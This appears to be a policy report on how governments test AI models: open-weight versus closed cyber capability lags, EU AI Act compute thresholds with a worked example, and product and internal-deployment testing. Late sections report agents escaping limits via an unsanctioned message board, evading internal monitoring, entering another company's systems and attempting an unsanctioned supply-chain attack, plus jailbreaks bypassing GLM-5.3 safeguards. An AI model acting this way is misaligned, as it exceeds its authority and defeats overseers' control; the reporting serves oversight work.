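| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, all subjects | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
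| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, hacking | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI, short hacking tasks | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI, cyber ranges | Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months |

The two bodies agree closely on GLM-5.2's hacking ability, which makes it somewhat less likely that either result is an accident of method. The lower rows also show that the gap varies by task. Open models can be four months behind on short exercises and nearly seven on long attacks, and UK AISI warns against applying its cyber results to other abilities.

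If the gap between closed and open-weight models is fairly stable, a test of today's closed model is also a forecast of what anyone will soon be able to download. With a lag of 4 to 7 months, an attack that a closed model can first carry out in January would be possible with an open-weight model between May and August. Companies and hospitals would have those months to patch their systems before attackers could use the same ability without filters.

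The first big test of the forecast came in December 2026. That spring, the closed models Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that UK AISI had measured. In July, the institute would not predict whether open models could repeat them. UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Moonshot's model, released in October with its weights following in November, performed about as well on three new cyber ranges as Anthropic's Mythos 5 from June. The institute concluded that the gap between open and closed models had broadly held.

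In that comparison, Kimi completed the attack on the easiest range in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two (Martin, 2026, *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*). On a harder version, Kimi succeeded once and Mythos 5 not at all, and neither broke into the most difficult network. These numbers are too small to establish that Kimi is the better hacker, and because none of the ranges had human defenders, the results do not show that it could get into a well-run bank. But Kimi refused no tasks, and each successful attack cost about $42. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models to reach the abilities of today's closed frontier models in 2027.

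The House Homeland Security Committee argues that Chinese models can no longer be assumed to stay safely six months behind in cybersecurity. Its main example is GLM-5.3, which an American developer found comparable to Mythos Preview, announced five months earlier. That gap is within the range UK AISI had already measured, so the example does not show that the American lead has collapsed. The greater worry is that a model five months behind the frontier can now do more than one with the same lag could before.

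The forecast could be wrong in either direction. The committee attributes much of China's progress to outputs that Chinese companies harvested from American models. If so, better protection against harvesting might lengthen the lag. The committee also notes reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models, which would leave evaluators without either the forecast or the weights.

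### Whether the results come too late

An evaluator that tests a model only after its weights are public can't prevent their release. CAISI published its first results on DeepSeek's R1 about eight months after the model came out, by which time downloads of the company's models had risen by nearly 1,000%. CAISI has since become faster, dating its GLM-5.2 report 22 days after that model's release. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, wants the Commerce Department to publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of any major Chinese release, according to Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守* (2026). Three days would be enough for question sets and simple jailbreaks but probably not for a careful series of long simulated attacks.

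Some Chinese developers now leave a gap between launching a model and publishing its weights. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026 and planned to release the weights by July 27. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* came out between those dates, on July 23. Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, which tests whether models can turn 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. The leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious result, running code of the attacker's choice, while the best models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. However, it completed "The Last Ones" in one of ten attempts.

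This was early enough to warn defenders, but because of how Kimi K3 was hosted, UK AISI and CAISI could run only selected tests. They estimated its overall hacking ability from ExploitBench alone, which left a wide margin of error. So far, evaluators have had to choose between an early result with limited access and a thorough one after the weights are public.

A developer can also use the time before it releases a model's weights to test and strengthen its safeguards. In August, Z.ai announced that GLM-5.3 was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks to do this, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The delay doesn't seem to have achieved much. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past the safeguards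 between 64% and 100% of the time. They work for Anthropic, a competitor, and report that the same attacks failed against Claude, but anyone with the weights can check their result for GLM-5.3. In its own assessment on September 17, CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model to date.

Test results can still help defenders and buyers even if they arrive three weeks after a model's release. For example, a company choosing a model for its customer service can avoid one that is easy to hijack.

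### Political yardsticks and the wrong product

A government that tests its rival's models has an interest in the outcome. When CAISI published its DeepSeek evaluation, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described it as a test of "American vs. adversary AI" and said it showed that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. In an introduction to the think tank's report, republished by Huxiu, a Chinese editor calls the report a product of adversarial thinking and treats the security threats it describes as a pretext for holding China back.

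It is reasonable to suspect bias, because the choice of comparison can favor one side even when every number is accurate. In CAISI's published scores, DeepSeek V3.1 looks far behind GPT-5, but its results are mixed against gpt-oss, the only American open-weight model in the group. V3.1 scored lower than gpt-oss on Cybench (40.0% against 49.5%) but higher on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems (54.8% against 42.6%). NIST also announced in 2025 that DeepSeek's models cost more to use than comparable American ones, but it based this on one American model that did similar work for 35% less on average. The censorship test counts only the Chinese Communist Party's narratives. Its results are relevant to a newspaper choosing a model, but they don't show whether the model could help someone build a weapon.

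CAISI's later work is the best answer to the charge of bias, and its measurements deserve more trust than the press releases. It reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than its closest American competitor on five of seven benchmarks, and that GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking better than other open-weight models. It also reproduced some of the developers' own scores to check that it had set the models up properly. UK AISI, whose government has less at stake in the rivalry, reached a similar result on GLM-5.2's hacking ability. Anyone, including Chinese researchers, can also rerun the public benchmarks because the weights are open. They can't rerun private ones such as PortBench, but some of the widest gaps were on public tests, including ExploitBench, where Kimi K3 trailed the leading American models by 44 points.

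Another objection is that a Chinese company's own service can differ from the weights people download. The company may add filters, extra censorship or different instructions, and a test of the weights cannot show what it does with customers' data. CAISI acknowledges that tests of Z.ai's service might give different results, especially on security and safeguards. CAISI also compared the safeguards of GLM-5.2 without added filters to those of American models with their filters switched on.

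The right way to test a model depends on who will use it. CAISI tested downloaded weights, which was right for attackers, who will run them on a private machine with no company filter, and for businesses that will do the same to keep their data in-house. It was the wrong test for people who use a Chinese company's app. Even UK AISI does not always test downloaded weights. *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) reports that it ran Kimi K3.1 Pro through an online service, and Mythos 5 with its safeguards disabled.

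### What a small staff can learn from a model that is behind

If open models trail closed ones by 4 to 7 months, an evaluator with few staff may learn more from testing the newest closed model, because it will already have seen those abilities by the time an open model reaches the same level. CAISI's evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking fits this objection fairly well. The model was only slightly better than one CAISI had already tested, and in its first month people downloaded it from Hugging Face a tenth as often as DeepSeek R1.

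Forecasting the abilities of open-weight models requires testing closed models as well, because those tests show which abilities open models are likely to gain next. Only testing the open models can confirm that they have gained them. These tests are also fairly cheap once an evaluator has built the tasks for closed models. UK AISI estimated that one long attempt at a cyber range cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, against roughly $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6. Staff time costs more than the attempts themselves, but evaluators don't have to negotiate access to open-weight models.

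UK AISI limits the work by testing only the open-weight models that might lead in hacking ability at release. That seems a sensible compromise for a small body, because it can run a standard set of tests on each likely leader and save retraining and expert work for models that come close to a dangerous ability. An evaluator that skipped open models altogether would have to guess how much time defenders have left.

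## The case for testing every model above a legal threshold

Neither approach described so far covers a closed model whose developer declines to share it. Supporters of a legal duty want to close that gap with a law that defines which models need testing and doesn't let their developers refuse.

The case for a legal threshold rests partly on fairness between companies. A voluntary system puts cautious developers at a disadvantage to rivals that do not take part. A legal duty covers every company in the same position, including those on bad terms with the government. A published definition also lets developers know in advance whether they are covered, which they could not know under the US framework of August 2026 while its text was secret.

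The European Union's AI Act is the most developed law of this kind. It requires developers to evaluate every model above a threshold for serious risks, but it does not require the government to test each one. The European Commission, the EU's executive, supervises developers through its AI Office. It can check their work and test the models itself if necessary.

### Which models the Act covers

The Act's strictest duties apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning they are advanced enough to do widespread damage to public health, safety or society. Under *Article 51*, a model is in this class if it has "high impact capabilities", and the law presumes that it does once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic, such as one multiplication). The European Commission can also designate a model below that line if its abilities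 or impact are equivalent, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists.

A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) note that companies allocate computing power before training begins, so they should estimate the total amount of training compute before they start the main run. The AI Office can therefore learn about a model months before it exists. This early notice may be the law's biggest practical advantage over voluntary testing, because an evaluator that knows a model is coming can plan its staff's time.

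A company can argue that its model is not among the most advanced, even though it is above the threshold. The company must supply evidence, such as actual or forecast benchmark results, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. It cannot win the argument by pointing to its safeguards, because the Commission considers that a model with dangerous abilities still poses a systemic risk even if it has good filters. The Commission sees the filters as part of managing that risk.

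The Act applies to any developer that places a model on the EU market, wherever the developer is based. Placing a model on the market includes selling access online and uploading weights that people in the EU can download. A foreign developer must also appoint a representative in the EU. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that free, open-source models are exempt from some of the paperwork unless they pose systemic risk. Z.ai or Moonshot would therefore have the same duties as OpenAI for a model above the threshold.

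Enforcing those duties would be harder against a company with little staff or revenue in Europe. A developer can also avoid being covered by the law by clearly excluding the EU from its model's distribution and use. If a European company builds the model into a product anyway, that company is the responsible provider under the guidelines, even though it may know very little about how the original developer trained the model.

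### A worked example

For many language models, a short formula gives a fair estimate of training compute:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters (the model's learned numbers) and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training run. For each token, making a prediction takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more, which gives the 6.

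The European Commission (2025) gives this formula for dense models, which use every parameter for every token, so it defines P as the total number of parameters. Many newer models use only some of their parameters, called active parameters, for each token. Counting only the active parameters gives a better estimate of the computation these models perform.

Suppose a developer trains a model with 100 billion active parameters on 15 trillion tokens:

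6 × (100 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 9 × 10^24

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10^24 floating-point operations. This is 10% below the legal threshold of 10^25, so the law presumes nothing about the model. With 17 trillion tokens, the total is 1.02 × 10^25, and the developer has to notify the European Commission. The model crosses the threshold at about 16.7 trillion tokens, but it is unlikely to become noticeably more dangerous at that point.

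The guidelines also let developers estimate compute from their hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the running time, the chips' peak speed and the average share of that speed they achieve. An H100, a common Nvidia training chip, has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second. The 15-trillion-token run would take about 21 days on 10,000 H100s running at half that speed. The model would cross the threshold after a little over two more days of training.

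Developers' estimates need only be accurate to within 30%, so a company that reports 9 × 10^24 could have used as much as 1.17 × 10^25 and still have followed the guidelines. Two companies with identical models could honestly report figures on opposite sides of the threshold. An estimate guarantees that a model is below the threshold only if it is under about 7.7 × 10^24. The Commission would need the developer's training records to check any estimate closer to the threshold.

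### What training compute misses

If D counts only the tokens in pretraining, the long first run on a huge amount of text, the formula misses all the computing that follows. The legal definition also includes fine-tuning and the computing developers use to generate training data that they keep private. If a company generates 100 practice answers and trains the model on the best ten, it must count the computing for all 100. The 15-trillion-token model in the example would cross the threshold if later training added just over 10^24 operations, about 11% of its pretraining, and a developer or regulator who relied on the pretraining figure would wrongly conclude that it was below the threshold.

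Even the broader definition leaves out the computing a model uses when it runs. A model can often solve harder problems if it gets more time to reason or better tools, or if someone runs many copies of it on the same task. None of these changes the training total.

Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a more capable "parent" model, creates a larger gap. Under the guidelines, developers need not count the compute used to train the parent. Suppose a parent took 5 × 10^25 operations to train, and a developer uses it to train a model with 20 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens. Training the small model takes 1.2 × 10^24 operations, about an eighth of the threshold, although it has learned from a model that took around 40 times as many. If the developer kept the parent's answers private, it would also have to count the compute used to generate them, but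 that is usually far less than the compute used to train the parent. Similarly, if Chinese companies have trained models on outputs harvested from American ones, as the House committee alleges, the compute used to train the American models doesn't count toward the Chinese models' totals.

These rules do not cover some specialized models, whatever their size. The guidelines normally treat a model as general-purpose only if it was trained with more than 10^23 operations and can generate language, or images or video from text. It must also be able to do a wide range of tasks. The guidelines exclude, for example, models trained only to play chess or forecast the weather, even with 10^24 operations. They do not discuss biology, but the same reasoning would seem to exclude a model trained only on genetic sequences, even though such a model might help an expert design a dangerous virus.

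The Commission can fix some of these problems by designating models. A distilled model with exceptional abilities could be a good candidate. But this power covers only general-purpose models, so it does not help with narrow biological ones. The Commission must also notice the model first, which is harder when the developer had no duty to announce it.

### What the Commission can demand

*Article 91* lets the European Commission require a developer's documentation and any other information it needs to judge whether the developer is complying. If that information is insufficient, *Article 92* allows the AI Office to evaluate the model. The office can also evaluate a systemic-risk model to investigate the risk, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel. In both cases it must first consult a board of representatives from the member states. Being above the threshold therefore does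 not by itself trigger a government test.

If an evaluation raises serious concern, the Commission can request mitigations. The European Commission's *Article 93* also lets it ask the company to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A company can instead offer commitments, which the Commission can make legally binding. Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, a company that refuses access to a model or supplies misleading information can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph (2026) calculates in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that 3% would be more than €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company. The €15 million maximum applies to companies with a turnover below €500 million, so a small developer could face a proportionally much heavier fine.

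The original law mentioned access through an online interface and access to source code, but left the rest vague. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the detailed rules. Access may include the model's weights, the infrastructure that hosts it and every level of access the company gives its own employees. The company must not impose technical limits that materially impede the evaluation. The Commission can also require the company to switch off logging so that the company cannot watch what the testers do.

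The same regulation lets the Commission order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and the company appears to have broken the law. These measures include keeping a model off the market. The Act does not otherwise require the Commission's approval before a release.

### Outside evaluators under the Code of Practice

Most outside testing under the Act is meant to happen without the Commission. In July 2025 the Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a set of commitments that developers can sign to show how they comply with the Act. Signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Meta is the most prominent company that has not signed, according to Christoph. The Act still applies to Meta, and according to the guidelines, companies that haven't signed may get more requests for information and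 model access. Meta has no testing agreement with CAISI either, so its case shows fairly clearly what a law adds to voluntary commitments.

Signatories commit to having qualified, independent outsiders evaluate their systemic-risk models, in addition to their own tests. The two main exceptions are if the model is similar to, or safer than, one that has already gone through the process, or if the company searched early for qualified evaluators and found none. In the second case, the company must allow for the extra uncertainty in its own assessment.

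The Code calls for evaluators to have "appropriate" access but does not define the term, although researchers have proposed matching levels of access to the Code's requirements. A company might reasonably think that a week with the public version is appropriate, while the evaluator thinks the test requires a month with a helpful-only model (one without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests). The company is in a strong position because it chooses the evaluator and controls the model. The July regulation gives far-reaching access rights to the Commission and the experts it appoints, but not to evaluators hired by companies.

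The Commission has been lenient about this so far. In its guidelines, it says it will take into account that outside evaluation is still developing and that evaluators' methods may be inconsistent at first. It could clarify the standard by telling companies which kinds of access it considers inadequate, or by asking evaluators what access they received.

### The first months of enforcement

The duties on developers have applied since August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them for another year. Its AI Office began enforcing them on August 2, 2026, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). For models that were on the market before August 2025, developers have until August 2027 to comply.

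Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers in the EU, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office sent its first formal requests on August 24 and asked developers of systemic-risk models extra questions about their additional duties. The requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, but the technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, did not say which companies had received them. The office also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing and opened a channel for whistleblowers.

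In October, dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic after their AI systems carried out cyberattacks that summer. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, says the EU AI Office acted after finding that the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient. Virkkunen said the requests covered security, monitoring and "external evaluation", so the Commission seems interested in how outsiders test these models.

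The regulator may not be able to act on what it learns. Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these cases, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). One likely difficulty is that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research or development before they reach the market, and at least one of the incidents, OpenAI's, happened during testing. But the Commission's guidelines treat a model's life as starting with its main training run, and they count serious cyberattacks related to a model among the incidents that developers must report. The guidelines are not binding, so a court may eventually have to decide.

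The AI Office had apparently not opened a formal evaluation of any model by early December 2026. The law expects it to ask for information first, so the lack of an evaluation after four months is weak evidence of timidity. Christoph compares the AI Act with the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on large online platforms. The Commission opened proceedings against X within months after that law took effect for the largest platforms, but its early cases produced no fines in the first year. Still, no compulsory government test of a frontier model is known to have taken place in Europe, so nobody can yet say how well one works there.

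### Proposals in the US and Britain

In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would create a testing program in the Department of Energy, whose laboratories already do classified work on nuclear weapons. Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to take part and hand over their code, training data and weights on request. A company that deployed such a model without complying would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

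The bill's threshold is ten times as high as Europe's. The model with 100 billion active parameters would need about 167 trillion training tokens to reach it, so the bill would not require tests of many models that developers must report to the Commission. But developers would have to participate in the testing program to deploy a model above the threshold, while in Europe the government may never test such a model.

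California's SB 53, which the governor signed the same month, also sets its threshold at 10^26 operations but imposes a lighter duty. The largest developers must publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but they don't have to give their models to a government tester. As of June 2026, Congress had not required developers to submit models, and that month the government used export controls against Anthropic instead. A testing law would have a published threshold, which those controls lacked.

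The British debate is about giving UK AISI a "statutory footing". This could mean only establishing the institute in law, which would make it harder for a minister to close or redirect it, or also giving it the power to demand models. The Labour Party's 2024 manifesto promised binding regulation for the few companies developing the most powerful models. That November Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said legislation would make the companies' voluntary testing agreements binding and turn the institute into an arm's-length body.

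The institute still lacks that power. Its move into the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, announced in July 2026, brings it closer to the center of government rather than making it more independent. The case for a legal right to test models has become stronger since American companies withheld models from Britain in 2026. But a British law might not have changed their decision. Britain is a much smaller market than the EU, and a company could respond to an unwelcome demand by launching late in Britain or not at all.

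### Whether compulsion gets better tests

The evaluators worry most that a company forced to cooperate will give them only the minimum. Companies know things that are hard to demand in writing, such as which software setup gets the best performance from a model, or which odd result worries their engineers. A company that expects a fine may send every answer through its lawyers. The evaluators could then have complete formal access and still underestimate what the model can do.

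The July regulation partly addresses this. With the weights and employee-level access, the Commission's experts could retrain a model to remove its refusals even if the company didn't want to help. They would need time and skill to do it well, though, and the company's engineers could probably do it faster. The AI Office also encourages informal contact while companies are still training their models, and it can hold a "structured dialogue" before it requests access. A company may be more forthcoming in those talks if it knows that the office can order access anyway. This seems the most plausible way for the powers to improve testing, but there would be little public evidence of it.

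A legal power to compel access adds little when a company would willingly give testers everything, but even limited access is an improvement when the company would otherwise give nothing. A sensible government would try to keep the good voluntary arrangements and use its powers on companies that don't cooperate voluntarily.

A different weakness of thresholds is that they go out of date. As training methods improve, dangerous models can appear below the threshold, while cheaper chips bring models above it that are far behind the frontier. The Act requires the Commission to adjust the threshold when necessary, and under the Commission's guidelines "high-impact capabilities" is a moving standard, since it refers to the most advanced models of the time. But if the Commission raises the threshold to follow the frontier, it may drop models that are as dangerous as they were before, such as one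 that can help someone make a weapon. Compute is therefore more useful for deciding who must notify the government than for deciding which models are dangerous.

The shortage of testers is probably the most serious problem. The AI Office unit responsible for evaluations had 36 people when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). UK AISI has far more technical staff but no law to enforce. Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommends having at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, and notes that planned amendments to the Act would give the office more duties.

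The Commission can appoint outside experts to do evaluations, and may keep a standing list of them. In judging their independence, it must consider whether they have had contracts with the model's developer, or any other developer, in at least the previous 12 months. The rule makes sense, because an evaluator who hopes for more work from a company may be lenient with it. But it also counts against many of the people who know how to test frontier models, since AI companies are the main customers for that skill.

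The AI Office can send questions to every developer above the threshold with fairly little effort, and the law requires them to answer. But it can examine only a few models in depth, so it will still need some criterion besides the threshold to choose which ones to test.

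## The case for testing products in use and models used inside companies

Testing leading models before release, testing foreign ones once they are available and testing everything above a legal threshold all focus on a model's release. Two groups of critics think this misses much of the danger. One group argues that harm comes from finished products, so evaluators should test those as people use them. The other argues that the danger begins before release, when a company uses a new model for its own research.

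### Why a model's score does not carry over to a product

A chatbot or coding assistant is a system built around a model, and each part of the system can change what the model does. Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) gives the example of a model that makes things up. On its own, the model might invent a historical fact. In a customer-service chatbot, it could invent a refund policy. If the chatbot can also issue refunds, it might pay the wrong one or claim to have paid one when it hasn't. A general-knowledge test measures only how often the model gets facts like the historical one wrong.

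Tools let a model take many steps in a row, so small error rates add up. Suppose an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and cannot correct its mistakes. It will finish a 50-step job without an error only about 61% of the time. If the developer adds a check that catches and corrects nine errors out of ten, the figure rises to 95%. The same model could therefore look much more reliable in one product than in another.

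Filters have a similar effect, but its size depends on how many times the user tries. If a filter stops 95% of harmful answers, someone who asks once has a 5% chance of getting one. Someone who tries 14 wordings of the request has about an even chance of getting at least one, assuming the attempts are independent. A tester therefore needs to know whether the product blocks people who keep trying.

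Even a test of the whole system can miss how people use it. *AI Safety Evaluations*, an explainer from CSET, a Georgetown University research center, distinguishes tests of a model's outputs from tests of its effects on users' behavior and decisions. A tool that summarizes medical notes could be accurate 98% of the time and still cause harm if doctors stopped reading the notes themselves.

### The Ada Lovelace Institute's argument

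*Safety first?* (2024), from the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent British research body, applied this criticism to UK AISI six months after AISI was founded. The Ada Lovelace Institute had spoken to dozens of people who work on AI evaluations, along with safety experts in fields such as pharmaceuticals. It concluded that model tests were useful for exploring what models can do but could not establish that products were safe.

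One argument for testing products in use is that small changes to a product can alter its behavior unpredictably and even override its safety features. A developer could therefore give the government one version and sell another that behaves differently, which the Ada Lovelace Institute called a "bait-and-switch" dynamic. The institute's more basic argument is that safety depends on where and how people use a system. A drug regulator knows what a new cancer drug is for and can weigh its benefits against its risks, but someone testing a general-purpose model doesn't know whether it will be used in a homework app or a hospital.

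It called for UK AISI to work with sector regulators on tests for particular uses, perhaps starting with AI tools the government was piloting. It also called for both the institute and the regulators to have legal powers to see models and training data and to block unsafe releases. It noted that established safety regulators typically cost more than £100 million a year and suggested that fees on industry might be necessary. Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar?* (2024), a longer report, examined the evaluations that policymakers were building into their plans. According to ITPro's *AI safety tests inadequate, says Ada Lovelace Institute*, the report recommended evaluations designed for specific regulators, such as healthcare tests for healthcare regulators.

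Some of this criticism is out of date, because companies now share many more models with UK AISI before release than they did in early 2024. CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* reports that the Ada Lovelace Institute recently called UK AISI's work "world-leading". But earlier access to models does not answer the objection about context.

That objection is very strong for harms like bad medical advice or unfair hiring, where the setting largely determines what counts as a failure. It is weaker for deliberate misuse. Someone who wants to break into a power company will choose their own tools and instructions, and will avoid a product's filters if they can. For that threat, testing the model at its most capable is more informative than testing any one product.

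### How evaluators test a system

Singapore AISI's guide advises testers to begin with what could go wrong in a particular product and what would happen if its safeguards failed. They should then reproduce the conditions of real use, including the product's filters, tools and memory of past conversations, in an isolated copy so that tests don't affect live services. The test material should match the product's job, which for a medical documentation tool means summaries of clinician-patient conversations instead of multiple-choice questions.

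For agents, the guide recommends checking both the result and the steps taken to reach it, including whether the agent used the right tool, whether the file actually changed, and whether the agent's account of its work matches what it did. Where no accepted pass mark exists, testers can define some failures as unacceptable and compare the rest of the results with those of an earlier version or of humans. If the system leaks private data, testers can test its parts separately to find out whether the leak occurs when the agent uses a tool or when it writes its answer.

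Singapore's and South Korea's institutes used a joint exercise on agents to work on building realistic test environments. Singapore has also tried its approach on real applications in the Global AI Assurance Pilot. The findings Singapore AISI reports from this kind of work are mainly about method. Good test data is harder to produce than it looks, and testers should check it with experts and against records of real use. Human graders are the most reliable but too slow for large tests. Language models can grade more answers, but their grades vary between runs and they may share the biases of the system under test.

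Singapore AISI also found that results from different deployments are hard to compare. This is a serious drawback for a national evaluator, because a score for one hospital's chatbot may not apply to another hospital's, whereas a score for GPT-5 is relevant to everyone who uses it.

According to the AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, members of the international network agree that evaluators should test systems as well as models, but how best to do so remains an open question. They also agree that the purpose of a test should determine whether it measures a model's best performance or its performance in ordinary use. These purposes need separate tests, because a tester looking for dangerous abilities might remove the filters and supply excellent tools, while a product tester has to leave the product as customers find it.

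The network completed its first best-practice document around its July 2026 meeting in Seoul (AI Security Institute, *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*, 2026). The document covers choosing benchmarks, making results comparable, elicitation and keeping records. Singapore's guide to testing systems came out separately as one member's contribution, so the network has yet to agree on a standard method. The network plans to focus particularly on agents next.

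### Which products a safety body should take on

Testing products has no obvious stopping point. If a company offers an assistant with three models, four sets of tools and ten languages, there are 120 combinations to test, and monthly updates would raise that to 1,440 a year. Even UK AISI could not fully test one such product.

According to the AI Security Institute's summary, France's institute, INESIA, advises evaluators with limited resources to ask before starting who will use the result, for which decision, and what finding would change that decision. For an AI tool that reads X-rays, a medical regulator makes the decision, and it has doctors on its staff and the power to keep the tool out of hospitals. For a loan-approval system, a financial regulator decides. A safety body can lend these regulators methods and technical staff, but it would add little by repeating their work.

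That leaves safety bodies with products that could do serious damage across many sectors and that no single regulator is well placed to judge. General-purpose agents that operate computers are the clearest example, especially coding agents that companies let into their own networks. AI tools that the government buys are also a sensible choice, because it can demand access as a condition of sale. The weakness of this division is that some sector regulators have few people who understand AI, and a product that spans two sectors could easily go unevaluated.

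Technical evaluators also can't detect some causes of harm. Tech Policy Press' *Beyond Safe Models* argues that even a technically sound system can do harm in an organization that rewards the wrong thing, such as cutting costs. Prompting a model won't reveal that a call center penalizes staff for overruling it, but an inspector with the right to interview staff might find out.

### Models at work inside the companies

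Internal use raises concern because developers use their models before customers do, often with fewer restrictions. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that companies often use helpful-only models for their own research. Companies may also let a model read private code, launch training runs and direct other AI systems. Unlike a customer's chatbot, an internal research agent might be able to alter the developer's servers.

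*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) defines internal deployment by the work a model does. The definition covers any model that does AI research, produces training data, evaluates other models or maintains core infrastructure for its developer, even if the public can also use it. This seems the better definition for an evaluator, because a model that has been on sale for months may still be more dangerous inside the company than outside it.

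They worry mainly about what such a model could do to its successors. If it were misaligned (pursuing goals its developer did not intend) or compromised by an attacker, it could distort safety research, plant weaknesses in code or corrupt the next model's training data. A government that tested only the next model might find a flaw but be unable to trace its source, or miss the flaw altogether. A strong internal model may also help a company produce the next one sooner than outsiders expect. Anthropic said its staff's productivity had risen fourfold on average with Mythos Preview.

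The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 involved OpenAI models in internal testing. *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), a letter from the chair of the science committee to the AI minister, says several agents escaped their limits by communicating through an unsanctioned message board. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) adds that the models evaded OpenAI's internal monitoring and that the company temporarily slowed model development afterwards. The paper also cites an August news report that a Meta model under test got into another company's systems.

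The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) drew a similar lesson from the failure of its own cyber tests that summer. A model that AISI has identified as Mythos 5 attempted an unsanctioned supply-chain attack, which is an attack through software that its targets rely on. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* reports that in some runs the agent did this even though it had the instructions it needed to solve the task properly. AISI said that this incident and those at OpenAI and Anthropic pointed to a shift in risk from people misusing public models towards agents exceeding their authority in internal research or other privileged settings.

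The UK AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), published on October 12, warns that progress has outpaced several safety practices, "especially with risks now emerging earlier, during AI development itself". The institute lists the practices and controls it considers most urgent and offers to work on them with developers. It hopes the results could later inform formal technical standards, but says it is not trying to impose requirements. This is a cautious response to a large problem, since the institute has no legal right to see what happens during development.

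Others want firmer rules. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a November report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists weak controls on internal deployment, training and containment among ten gaps in Britain's safety framework. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. (Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful attempts.) Such documents would be more useful if someone outside the company could check them.

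### What the law requires about internal use

California, New York and the EU all expect developers to plan for and report on the risks of using models internally, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers’ Internal AI Model Use*, a guide for companies by the Washington think tank IAPS. None of them relies on routine government testing of internal models.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they assess catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. They must review those assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company. They must also send the state's emergency services office a confidential summary every three months or on another reasonable schedule. They have 15 days to report a serious safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act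 is very similar but allows only 72 hours for ordinary incident reports and requires large developers to register with the state.

Kwon and Casper point out that neither of these laws defines "extensively", so a company can argue that a model is still in development. They also note that the states receive summaries instead of test data and cannot independently verify them. California is still deciding how to implement its law. Singer, Bateman and colleagues argue in *Trust but Verify* (2026) that the state's choices will affect AI governance well beyond its borders.

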